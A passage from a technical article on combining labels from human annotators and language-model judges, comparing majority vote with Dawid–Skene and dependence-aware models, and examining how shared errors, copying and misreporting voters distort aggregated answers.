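The five sets of real votes on which Zhang and colleagues compared starting points in 2014 also show how Dawid–Skene does against majority vote. The Dawid–Skene results here start from the majority's answers:

| Dataset | Possible answers | Votes per question | Votes per voter | Majority error | Dawid–Skene error | Errors removed |
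|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 2 | 39 | 108 | 24.07% | 11.11% | 54% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 2 | 10 | 49 | 10.31% | 7.12% | 31% |
| Document quality (TREC) | 2 | 4.6 | 116 | 34.86% | 30.02% | 14% |
| Dog breeds | 4 | 9.1 | 141 | 19.58% | 16.66% | 15% |
| Web search results | 5 | 5.8 | 88 | 26.93% | 15.74% | 42% |

Dawid–Skene beats majority voting on all five, but the size of the gain varies widely. The most striking result is on the bird questions, where it makes 12 errors out of 108 instead of 26, though this result rests on the fewest questions. It also shows the limits of adding votes, since all 39 voters answered every bird question and the majority was still wrong on nearly a quarter of them, probably because many voters made the same mistakes.

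When voters' errors are independent, the gap between majority voting and Dawid–Skene narrows as the number of votes per question grows. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, majority voting got 18.85% of answers wrong with about 20 votes per question, 7.97% with 50 and 1.57% with 100. Dawid–Skene's error rate was 11 percentage points lower with 20 votes and less than two points lower with 100, although the share of majority voting's errors that it removed rose with each increase in votes.

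*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) describes confusion matrices as effective when there are few votes per question, for example three or fewer, or when the voters are poor. It adds that majority vote still predominates in practice. How well reliabilities can be estimated depends on the number of votes per voter, which can be high even when each question has few. For example, 12 voters can share 1,500 questions so that each question gets only three votes but each voter casts hundreds, which is enough to estimate reliabilities well. If every voter answers only five questions, the weights will be mostly noise.

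In a broader comparison, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017) tested 17 methods on five datasets in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* and found that none was consistently the most accurate. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, compared six models that treat voters' ability and question difficulty in different ways. They describe such models as having proved better than majority vote at finding the correct labels. Both can be true, because weighting votes can usually beat majority vote even if no single weighting method is always best.

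### Votes from language models

In an October 2026 study, Rozza and colleagues tested nine small language models, each with at most three billion parameters. The best model answered 75.0% of the 1,560 questions correctly and the worst 24.4%, which is about chance on the multiple-choice questions that made up most of the test. A majority vote of all nine scored 63.0%, 12 points below the best model alone.

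Their full method reached 76.9%, but it also used more information. Each model answered every question eight times, and the method used the share of samples that went to each answer. Suppose two models each favor A by 55% to 45%, while a third favors B by 95% to 5%. Majority vote picks A, but averaging the shares gives B 62%. The study separated this effect from weighting by testing every combination:

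| What each model contributes | Equal weights | Weights without labels | Weights from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| Its most frequent answer in eight samples | 63.1% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
| The shares of its eight answers | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |

Rozza and colleagues credit 8.4 points to the shares and 5.5 to weighting, but this split depends on which is added first. If we add the weights first, they contribute 9.3 points and the shares add 4.6. The first row gives the fairest comparison with ordinary majority vote, because both methods use one answer per model. The second row shows that extra samples don't help an equally weighted vote if we keep only each model's most frequent answer.

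Weighting also overrules some correct majorities. With one answer per model, the correct answer was the single most popular one on 61% of questions. Majority vote got all of these right, while the weighted vote got 94.0% right, a loss of 3.7 points overall. On another 33% of questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but it wasn't the single most popular one. The weighted vote got 45.3% of these right and majority vote 6.2%, a gain of 13 points overall.

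The third column uses reliabilities estimated from the correct answers to half the questions. With answer shares, the label-free weights scored 0.6 points higher than these label-based weights. The 95% interval, allowing for refitting, runs from −0.6 to +2.0, so the study doesn't establish that either is better. The result is still good evidence that labels would have added little for these models.

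The results by subject are less uniform:

| Questions | Number | Best single model | Majority vote | Equal weights on shares | Label-free weights on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 240 | 72.6% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 74.8% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 120 | 59.8% | 71.5% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 600 | 80.2% | 67.5% | 75.4% | 80.1% |
| Choosing the next sentence (HellaSwag) | 600 | 73.7% | 55.8% | 67.1% | 73.9% |

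On science and sentence completion, weighting the votes raised the group only to the level of its best model. Most of the weighted vote's advantage over the best model came from the arithmetic problems, where even a plain majority vote beat the best model by nearly 12 points.

The arithmetic problems resemble the specialist case. They make up only 8% of the questions, and the model that did best on them got 74.2% of them right but only 41.0% of all questions. A single reliability understates that model's skill at arithmetic, but this had only a small effect on the results. One likely reason is that this method gives each model a weight of log(p/(1−p)) + log m, where m is the number of competing wrong answers. The second term is the same for every model and grows with m, so the weights are more nearly equal when there are many candidate answers. A model with a reliability of 0.75 has three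 times the weight of one with 0.41 when there are four options, but only 1.6 times the weight when there are about 18, the average for the arithmetic problems.

Weighting helped larger groups more reliably. Rozza and colleagues tested every subset of three, five and seven models from a set of nine. The weighted method beat equal weights on answer shares in 79% of groups of three, 98% of groups of five and all groups of seven. Because every group came from the same nine models, the test provides little evidence about other models, especially the much stronger ones now available.

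### The argument for plain majority

de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, recommend plain majority vote for labeling texts with 10 to 15 language models. Their protocol, from March 2026, gives four reasons:

1. Majority vote is simple and easy to interpret.
2. It needs no training data or settings.
3. Earlier studies found that it beats Dawid–Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good voters, because the more complex models overfit.
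4. It makes comparison with individual models straightforward.

The first reason is sound. The second is half right, because Dawid–Skene needs a prior and a starting point but, like majority voting, needs no training data. The third would be the most important, but one of the three works cited for it, the comparison by Paun and colleagues, favors models over majority vote in its summary. Overfitting is still a real risk when there are many possible answers and few votes per voter. The fourth applies to any method that produces one answer per question.

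To validate the protocol, de-Marcos and colleagues had 11 models label 1,000 texts from each of four benchmarks. Majority vote scored an F1 of 0.985 on encyclopedia entries, compared with the best model's 0.987. It scored 0.952 on film reviews, where the best model scored 0.961, and 0.791 on classifying the purpose of scientific citations, where the best model scored 0.819. Because these results only compare majority vote with individual models, they don't show whether weighting the votes would have done better.

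The news headlines in the same study provide a stronger argument for equal weights. The table shows the three models with the highest accuracy against human labels and the three that agreed most with the majority:

| Model | Agreement with majority | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-flash | 93.6% | 91.3% |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 95.2% | 90.4% |
| mistral-medium | 95.3% | 88.6% |
| gpt-5.1 | 96.8% | 86.4% |
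| claude-haiku-4-5 | 96.9% | 84.6% |
| grok-4-1-fast | 97.4% | 86.2% |

On the headlines, the most accurate model ranked tenth of 11 in agreement with the majority. Majority vote matched the human labels on 87.4% of the headlines, and most models agreed with the majority more often than that, so they probably shared many mistakes. Dawid–Skene also estimates reliability from agreement, so it would probably have given the most accurate model one of the lowest weights. But on the citations, the most accurate model also agreed most with the majority, so weighting could well have helped.

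### Which method is likely to win

| | Dawid–Skene is likely to win | Majority vote is likely to match or beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between voters | Some are experts, and others guess or are usually wrong | All have similar reliability |
| Votes per voter | About 100, or at least 20 for each estimated reliability | Fewer than 20 |
| Votes per question | About 3 to 10 | So many independent votes that the majority is almost always right |
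| Leaning towards an answer | Voters lean in different directions or to different degrees | Voters share a mild lean |
| Areas of skill | The same voters are good throughout | Different voters are good at different questions, and the analyst can't separate them |
| Shared mistakes | Rare | Common enough that the best voters often disagree with the rest |

To judge the first row from data, we can fit the one-coin model and calculate (average t)² ÷ (average t²). Sampling error makes voters look more unequal than they are. If every voter had a reliability of 0.7 and cast 20 votes, the ratio would be about 0.79 instead of 1, even if we scored their votes with an answer key. Correcting average t² as in the previous section's pilot procedure removes most of this bias.

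When voters share the same error rates, we can check whether majority vote is the best rule. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) studies this case and uses estimated error rates to certify that majority vote is optimal on real data. For example, suppose three voters are each right on 80% of questions whose answer is 1 and 70% of those whose answer is 0. If both answers are equally common, two votes for 1 give odds of about 2 to 1 in favor of 1, while a single vote for 1 gives odds of about 4.6 to 1 against it. Majority vote is therefore the best rule, and it remains the best as long as the answer is 1 on between 33% and 82% of questions. If the answer is 1 on 90% of questions, 1 is the more probable answer even when only one voter chooses it.

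For any other fit, counting the questions on which the two methods disagree shows how much their accuracies could differ. If they disagree on 3% of the questions, their accuracies can differ by at most three percentage points, and majority voting, the simpler method, may be good enough.

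## When voters share mistakes, copy one another or misreport

Dawid–Skene methods treat agreement as evidence of reliability because they assume that voters answer independently, given the true answer. Two voters who copy each other agree on every question. When each question has two possible answers, independent voters always agree only if both are always right or both are always wrong, so the method wrongly estimates that the copiers are perfectly accurate.

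### Two copies against three better voters

Suppose five voters answer many two-answer questions. Two of them always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. The other three are each right 70% of the time, independently of everyone else.

The pair's answer wins a majority vote unless all three other voters oppose it. When the pair is right, the majority is wrong only if the other three are all wrong, which has probability 0.027. When the pair is wrong, the majority is right only if the other three are all right, which has probability 0.343. Majority vote is therefore right with probability 0.6 × 0.973 + 0.4 × 0.343 = 0.721.

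Each copy agrees with the majority on 84.7% of questions, and each of the others on 69.3%. These scores give a log-odds weight of 1.71 to each copy and 0.82 to each independent voter. The copies' joint weight is 3.42 and that of the other three is 2.45, so the copies decide every question from the first answer update, and accuracy falls to 60%. Further rounds make the estimates worse:

| | Reliability of each copy | Reliability of each independent voter |
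|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Start | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| After 1 round | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.54 |

An analyst who knew about the copying would count the pair as one voter with a weight of 0.41. Each of the other three voters would have a weight of 0.85, so the pair could never overturn a majority of the three, and the answers would be right 78.4% of the time. Double-counting therefore lowers the accuracy of majority vote by about 6 percentage points and that of Dawid–Skene by about 18.

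Adding more questions doesn't help, because if the model treats the votes as independent, the final estimates make the votes on each question about 1.9 times as probable, on average, as the true reliabilities do. Over 100 questions, that becomes a factor of about 10²⁷. The fitted answer probabilities also approach 1, even though 40% of the answers are wrong.

### The effective number of votes

Most voters who share mistakes are not exact copies. To measure partial overlap, score each voter 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let φ be the average correlation between two voters' scores. If the scores all have variance σ², the average of k scores has variance σ²(1 + (k−1)φ)/k. An average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

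n = k ÷ (1 + (k−1)φ)

Kohli (May 2026) applied this formula to nine language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Their average correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The formula describes how noisy an equally weighted average is, so it doesn't limit what better weights could achieve. In the copying example, one of the ten pairs has a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average correlation is 0.1. The formula then gives 3.57 effective votes, although the group contains four independent opinions.

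### Nine language models as judges

The nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. Kohli treated the most common human label as correct. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, a judge chooses between two hypotheses. In a fourth test, RewardBench, a judge chooses the better of two responses.

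Kohli also ran a simulation to estimate how accurate the majority would have been if the judges' errors were independent. It used each judge's real confusion matrices, one each for items with low, moderate and high disagreement among people.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
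| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority of independent judges (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, shared errors lowered majority accuracy by 22 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.456, and slightly lowered majority accuracy, to 69.2%.

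Dawid–Skene scored 1.3 points lower than majority vote on MNLI and 0.8 points higher on AlphaNLI. These are net differences of 13 and 8 questions, so chance could explain part of both. The results are better evidence that Dawid–Skene helps little with such judges than that it does harm.

Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI to difficulty, but measures difficulty by human disagreement, which may miss items that are easy for people and hard for language models. The distinction matters little for Dawid–Skene, because either cause breaks conditional independence.

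Kohli's experiment is a weak test of the conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%. If each judge's weight was simply its accuracy, as the description suggests, the five worst judges outweighed the four best by 3.30 to 2.78, so the weights could break ties but never overturn a majority of five. On SNLI, an analyst with labels could have gained 6.5 points by giving all the weight to the best judge.

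### The same wrong answer

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues found a similar pattern. They gave 15 language models 305 legal questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best.

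The 87% figure is hard to interpret without a chance rate, which Manrique and colleagues don't give. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, any question that only one model missed scores 100%. If two models miss a question and pick wrong options at random, the expected score is 67%. Shared errors are still the most likely reason that 15 fairly accurate models did no better together.

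At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4% as a sign that the group "knows" the answers. They also conclude that no method without labels could recover those answers, but the only way of combining the models they tested was majority vote.

### Merging near-duplicates

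Any remedy has to stop counting one opinion several times. The simplest is to merge voters who nearly always make the same mistakes. This assumes that each voter in a merged group adds no information beyond what the others provide. That is exactly true of the two copies, so merging them restores the full 78.4%. Merging voters whose mistakes only partly overlap loses some information.

The evidence is against merging language models by developer. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number of votes on MNLI fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Models from the same developer had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for other pairs, but the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Rozza and colleagues found that shared ancestry didn't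 predict shared mistakes among their nine small models. The excess of identical wrong answers was 10.3 percentage points for pairs trained from the same base and 11.6 for other pairs.

Neither study measured accuracy after merging, so the evidence for grouping voters by their measured errors instead of their origin is indirect. Raw agreement is a poor guide to grouping, because two highly accurate independent voters also agree almost always. Distinguishing them from copies requires gold questions or the label-free tests for dependence in the next section.

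### Modelling links between voters

Instead of merging voters, we can add their links to the error model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from physics for questions with answers 0 and 1. Let xⱼ be voter j's vote. If the true answer is y, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to:

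exp[(sum of hⱼ(y) xⱼ over voters) + (sum of Wⱼₖ(y) xⱼxₖ over pairs of voters)]

The number hⱼ sets how readily voter j votes 1, and Wⱼₖ is positive if voters j and k tend to vote 1 together. If every Wⱼₖ is zero, this is the ordinary two-answer confusion-matrix model.

If the links between voters are the same whichever answer is true, they cancel out of the log-odds. The best rule is still a weighted vote, but its weights and threshold account for redundant voters. If the links differ, the log-odds include a term for each pair of voters, so agreement between two particular voters is itself evidence.

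For example, suppose two judges independently vote 1 on 80% of questions whose answer is 1. When the answer is 0, the same trick fools both judges on 30% of questions, and both vote 0 on the rest. Two votes for 1 are therefore 0.64/0.30 = 2.1 times as probable when the answer is 1 as when it is 0. A model that assumes independence gives a ratio of 0.64/0.09 = 7.1. A split vote can only happen when the answer is 1, but under the independent model it is slight evidence for 0, with a ratio of 0.16/0.21 = 0.76.

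Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring such links can cause errors that persist however many judges vote. In their example, the judges lean moderately towards 0 when the answer is 0. When the answer is 1, they vote in a landslide, with nearly all of them choosing the same answer, usually 1 but sometimes 0. A rule that assumes independence gets every landslide for 0 wrong. If half the answers are 1 and a fifth of those produce a landslide for 0, the rule is wrong on 10% of questions. A better rule answers 1 whenever there is a landslide in either direction, and its error rate approaches zero as the group grows.

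They also tested the models on votes from six language models, fitting them with EM and without labels:

| Accuracy | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Correctness of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Links the same for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Links that depend on the answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

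Modelling the links between voters helped more here than estimating reliabilities alone. This is the clearest evidence that some of the loss from shared errors can be recovered. But it comes from one set of judges, and the fits used between 1,000 and 3,000 items. The most flexible model has 43 unknowns with six voters and 241 with 15. With fewer than five voters, it has more unknowns than free frequencies.

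The analyst must also assume that links between pairs of voters capture all the dependence, and that the hidden variable the model finds is the true answer. The second assumption is risky because strong links can produce large majorities for either answer, even when the votes are unrelated to the truth. The theorems assume that the analyst knows the links, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open whether their approximate fitting procedure finds the right ones.

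### Hidden influences on every voter

Dependence can also arise when a feature of the material, such as a text's length, sways all the voters. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models judges' scores as the joint effect of true quality and such hidden influences. It splits the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix into a part with few nonzero entries, which describes direct links between judges, and a part that a few hidden factors can explain.

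One version, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest factor as quality. The other, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three groups with few links between them and analyses three-way products, much like the spectral method described earlier. It also uses the strongest factor to decide which hidden states mean "good". If the judges responded more to length than to quality, either version could measure length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings.

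They compared the methods on 11 to 20 judges with up to 14 billion parameters. CivilComments asks whether a comment is toxic, and the other datasets ask which of two texts is better or safer:

| Accuracy | Chatbot Arena | CivilComments | PKU (better) | PKU (safer) | SHP | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.7% | 69.1% | 70.1% | 69.8% | 62.6% | 60.0% |
| Plain average of scores | 55.1% | 69.0% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 63.4% | 68.3% |
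| Dawid–Skene | 54.6% | 73.5% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| CARE-SVD | 58.0% | 77.8% | 69.1% | 69.0% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| CARE-Tensor | 56.4% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid–Skene beat majority vote on three datasets, by as much as 10.5 points, but trailed it by 15 points on both PKU tests. Losses that large are much stronger evidence of harm than Kohli's results, though the study doesn't isolate the cause of the losses.

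The plain average is the fairer baseline for CARE because both use the judges' graded scores, whereas majority vote uses only which side each judge favours. CARE-Tensor beat the average on all six datasets. CARE-SVD beat it on only three and lost by 9 points on SHP. Zhao and colleagues report that CARE had the best result on five datasets, but that count uses the better version for each dataset, and an analyst without labels couldn't have known which one that was.

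Rozza and colleagues tried a different hidden variable, which they call a lure. They assume that each question has one wrong answer that attracts a group of voters, and that voters differ in how susceptible they are to it. With one answer per model, using the lure left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by 0.05 points. With the shares of eight sampled answers, it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points when the models were grouped by ancestry and by 0.4 when all nine formed one group. The models did share errors, but the votes alone may not show whether a popular answer is the truth or the lure.

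### Information from outside the votes

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 MNLI items. Reweighting their votes could not have given the right answers on these items unless it treated a vote for an answer as evidence against that answer. When voters share mistakes, the information needed to correct them has to come from outside their votes.

One option is to measure each voter's accuracy on a labelled sample. An and Dasgupta (2024), in *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method*, study a method that uses these measurements instead of a model of how votes arise. The method chooses the answer probabilities that do best in the worst case over all sets of answers consistent with the measured accuracies. An and Dasgupta prove that, as the measurements become exact, the result approaches the best possible weighted vote of its kind, and that Dawid–Skene can fail to.

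In the copying example, exact accuracies of 0.6 and 0.7 would give the two copies a joint weight of only 0.41. This rule is right 78.4% of the time, and the analyst doesn't need to know about the copying. The disadvantage is that someone has to label questions to measure accuracy, and with 100 labelled questions, each voter's measured accuracy would still have a margin of error of almost 10 points.

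The voters' reasoning can also help. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use another language model as an auditor to compare chains of reasoning where they diverge. On mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, the auditor found the right answer in 65% of cases on one benchmark and 82% on another. The approach works only if the voters explain their answers and the auditor doesn't share their mistakes.

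### Guessers, liars and coordinated groups

Voters may also answer carelessly or dishonestly. How much damage this does depends on whether they coordinate. Suppose four honest voters, each right 70% of the time, are joined by three others. The table assumes many questions, random tie-breaking and, in the first two rows, updates that find the true reliabilities:

| The three added voters | Weight of each | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
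|---|---|---|---|
| Guess independently | 0 | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| Lie independently and are right 30% of the time | −0.85 | 57.0% | 87.4% |
| Flip one coin and all give the same answer | Very large | 61.6% | 50.0% |

Dawid–Skene gives the guessers no weight, so accuracy is the same as for the honest voters alone. In a small sample, some guessers look slightly better or worse than chance, but their weights stay small. For example, Rozza and colleagues' weakest model had an estimated reliability of 0.23 on four-option questions, which gives it a weight of −0.11.

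Liars who vote independently are useful because the method can reverse their votes, as with Voter 4 in the ten-question example. Reversing votes works less well with more than two answers, since a lie then rules out one option without showing which of the others is right. On four-option questions, an honest voter with a reliability of 0.9 has a weight of 3.30. A liar with the same knowledge, who always picks at random from the options they believe are wrong, has a weight of −2.27. If the liars' votes carry more information than the honest voters' votes, the method may return the mirrored solution, which treats the liars as reliable.

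The coordinated group decides every question, even though its members know nothing about the correct answers. Each member agrees with the majority on 88% of questions and each honest voter on only 62%, so the group starts with a joint weight of 5.86 against the honest voters' 2.03. With ten honest voters instead of four, the group would start with 2.12 against 7.92, which is too little to decide every question.

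### Why a voter might misreport

If everyone wants the group to be right, nobody has a reason to lie when votes are weighted optimally. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) prove this in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* for committees that choose between two options. They assume that members' private opinions are independent given the true answer, and that members agree on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

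For every possible set of opinions, the optimal rule makes the best decision that those opinions allow. Misreporting only changes how the group's decision depends on those opinions, so it can't improve the decision on average. Honest voting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone.

When votes count equally, members can sometimes improve the group's decision by misreporting their opinions. Suppose a committee has two members, one of whom is always right, and ties go to "accept". The weaker member can let the expert decide by always voting "reject". In a larger example, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich consider three members with a reliability of 0.8 and two with 0.65, when one option is correct 60% of the time. If all five vote honestly, the majority is right 89.0% of the time. If the two weaker members cancel each other out by always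 voting for opposite options, this rises to 89.6%. With optimal weights and honest votes, the group is right 90.2% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the weights are correct and fixed in advance. Dawid–Skene estimates them from the same votes, and shared errors can make them badly wrong. Even a voter who wants only a correct decision may then have a reason to misreport. In the copying example, one of the two copies could raise the group's accuracy from 60% to 78.4% by answering at random, which would end the false agreement between them.

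### When weight brings pay or influence

Voters may also misreport if they benefit from a high reliability score. Without an answer key, paying for estimated reliability means paying for agreement. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that the answer is A but thinks there is an 80% chance that a common misconception will lead the group to choose B. If each match with the group's answer pays $1, reporting A earns $0.20 on average and reporting B earns $0.80. Voters could also avoid the work by always answering A, and if they all did, every estimated reliability would be 1.

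A voter who wants influence can answer honestly on most questions and lie on the few that matter to them. Someone who knows every answer but lies on five questions out of 100 would have an estimated reliability of about 0.95. On those five questions, the resulting weight of 2.94 is enough to outvote seven people who each have a reliability of 0.6. As in the earlier case of two areas of expertise, a single reliability doesn't show which questions a voter gets wrong.

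Peer-prediction payments are meant to make honesty profitable without an answer key. They are based on how often a voter agrees with a randomly chosen peer, minus how often the two would agree without looking at the questions. In a simple version for questions with two possible answers, a voter earns $1 if they and the peer agree on a question both answered, and loses $1 if their answer to a second question matches the peer's answer to a third.

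When the two answers are equally common, the expected payment to an honest voter with an honest peer is 2(p₁−½)(p₂−½) dollars. This is the same expression that links agreement to reliability in the three-voter formula. If the peer is honest and has a reliability of 0.75, the strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across different questions | Expected payment |
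|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with reliability 0.75 | 62.5% | 50% | $0.125 |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Always answer 1 | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Always lie | 37.5% | 50% | −$0.125 |

Voters earn the most by reporting honestly, as long as their peers are honest and better than chance. The payment also rewards effort, since a voter who improves from guessing to 0.75 accuracy earns an extra $0.125 per comparison. The organiser can scale up the payments until the extra money makes the effort worthwhile.

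The scheme still can't distinguish shared knowledge from a shared signal. Voters earn as much when everyone lies as when everyone is honest. Two voters who answer each question by a shared coin flip always agree on the same question, and their answers to different questions match half the time. They therefore earn $0.50, four times the payment to honest voters with a reliability of 0.75. Pairing voters at random from a large pool helps, because members of a coalition are then seldom paired with each other. If all honest voters have that reliability, joining the coalition pays more than honesty only when the coalition makes up more than a fifth of the pool.

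Voters can follow the same signal without agreeing to. Those who all choose the longer text, for example, can earn more than those who read both texts carefully. Paying for correct answers to some gold questions reduces this incentive, because voters who use the shortcut are paid on those questions only when it gives the right answer.

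## Checking the answers without a full answer key

Voters who share mistakes can produce a fit that converges, has a high likelihood and gets many answers wrong. Once several starting points have led to the same solution, four checks can expose such problems. The first two need only the votes, so it makes sense to run them before paying for gold questions:

| Order | Check | What it detects | What it misses |
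|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare each pair's agreement with the model's prediction | Links between voters, mixed difficulty | Links that the fit has absorbed into the reliabilities |
| 2 | Hide some votes and predict them | Overfitting, an error model that is too simple | Mirrored solutions, shared mistakes |
| 3 | Score the answers on gold questions | Wrong answers, whatever the cause | Failures on rare types of question |
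| 4 | Compare answer probabilities with accuracy on gold questions | Overconfidence | Differences among questions with the same probability |

### Agreement between pairs of voters

The formula for how often two one-coin voters should agree extends to confusion matrices. If errors are independent, the predicted rate is the one that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) uses to study honest voters:

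predicted agreement of i and j = sum over true answers k of θ(k) × (sum over answers l of πᵢ(k, l) πⱼ(k, l))

The pair's residual is the observed rate minus this prediction. A positive residual means the two voters agree more often than the model predicts.

Suppose three voters answer 400 two-answer questions and are each right on 70% of them. Voters 1 and 2 trained together, and both are right on 59% of the questions and both wrong on 19%. Voter 3's errors are independent of theirs. If we know the reliabilities from gold questions, the formula predicts 58% agreement for every pair, but Voters 1 and 2 agree on 78%. An agreement rate from 400 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain the 20-point excess.

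Without gold questions, the excess agreement between Voters 1 and 2 disappears. The three-voter formula turns agreement rates of 78%, 58% and 58% into reliabilities of 0.87, 0.87 and 0.61, which reproduce all three rates exactly. The residuals are all zero because the fit accounts for the link between Voters 1 and 2 by overestimating their reliabilities.

A fourth voter makes a misfit possible, but it can appear in the wrong place. If Voter 4 is also right 70% of the time and independent of the rest, the best-fitting reliabilities are about 0.87, 0.87, 0.61 and 0.61:

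| Pair | Observed agreement | Predicted from true reliabilities | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 (linked) | 78% | 58% | 78% |
| Voters 3 and 4 (independent) | 58% | 58% | 53% |
| Each other pair | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The only visible residual belongs to Voters 3 and 4, who have no link at all.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* found the same problem in simulations of four medical tests, two of which were linked in patients with the disease. Across 504 combinations of settings, residuals flagged the linked pair only 12.1% of the time, but flagged the pair of unlinked tests 64.9% of the time. About a quarter of the fits showed no clear residual for any pair. A large residual is therefore a good reason to distrust a fit, but it doesn't reliably show which voters to merge.

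Gold questions allow a more direct test, which *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) proposes for labels from people and machines. Among questions with the same gold answer, the test repeatedly shuffles one voter's votes and counts how often they match another voter's. Shuffling preserves both voters' error rates but breaks any link between their votes. If the real agreement is higher than in nearly all the shuffles, the two voters share mistakes. The paper also requires positive evidence that any dependence is small. This is safer when there are few gold questions, because an ordinary test would often miss a real link.

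### Predicting hidden votes

The second check hides a random tenth of the votes, fits the model to the rest, and predicts the hidden ones. If yⱼ(k) is the probability of answer k given the remaining votes on question j, then:

probability that voter i answers l = sum over k of yⱼ(k) × πᵢ(k, l)

Suppose that, given the other votes, the correct answer is 1 with probability 0.9, and that the voter whose vote we hid has reliability 0.8. The predicted probability that this voter chose 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The score for the hidden vote is log 0.74 = −0.30 if the voter chose 1 and log 0.26 = −1.35 otherwise. We can compare models by their average score over the hidden votes. If full confusion matrices predict these votes worse than a single reliability per voter does, they are overfitting.

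A related check simulates new vote tables from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, applied both checks to dental X-rays and to crowdsourced judgments of whether one sentence implies another. On both datasets, Dawid–Skene predicted too many questions with a middling number of positive votes. This is expected when difficulty varies, because easy questions produce more near-unanimous votes than average error rates would. The model that best predicted left-out votes included separate error rates, question difficulty and a measure of how well each question separates good voters from bad. However, no model reproduced the crowdsourced votes well.

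A model can predict votes well even when its answers are wrong. The mirrored solution gives the hidden vote above the same probability, 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. In the earlier example with two copies among five voters, the fit gets 40% of the answers wrong, yet it predicts either copy's hidden votes perfectly from the other's votes. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) also warns that predictive checks don't catch every way such a model can fail.

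More elaborate models don't remove the problem. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of studies on diagnosing schistosomiasis, reports that with ten or fewer tests it is very hard to tell different forms of dependence apart by how well they fit the data, even though the competing models give substantially different estimates of accuracy. It proposes establishing the true answer for some patients.

### Drawing and using gold questions

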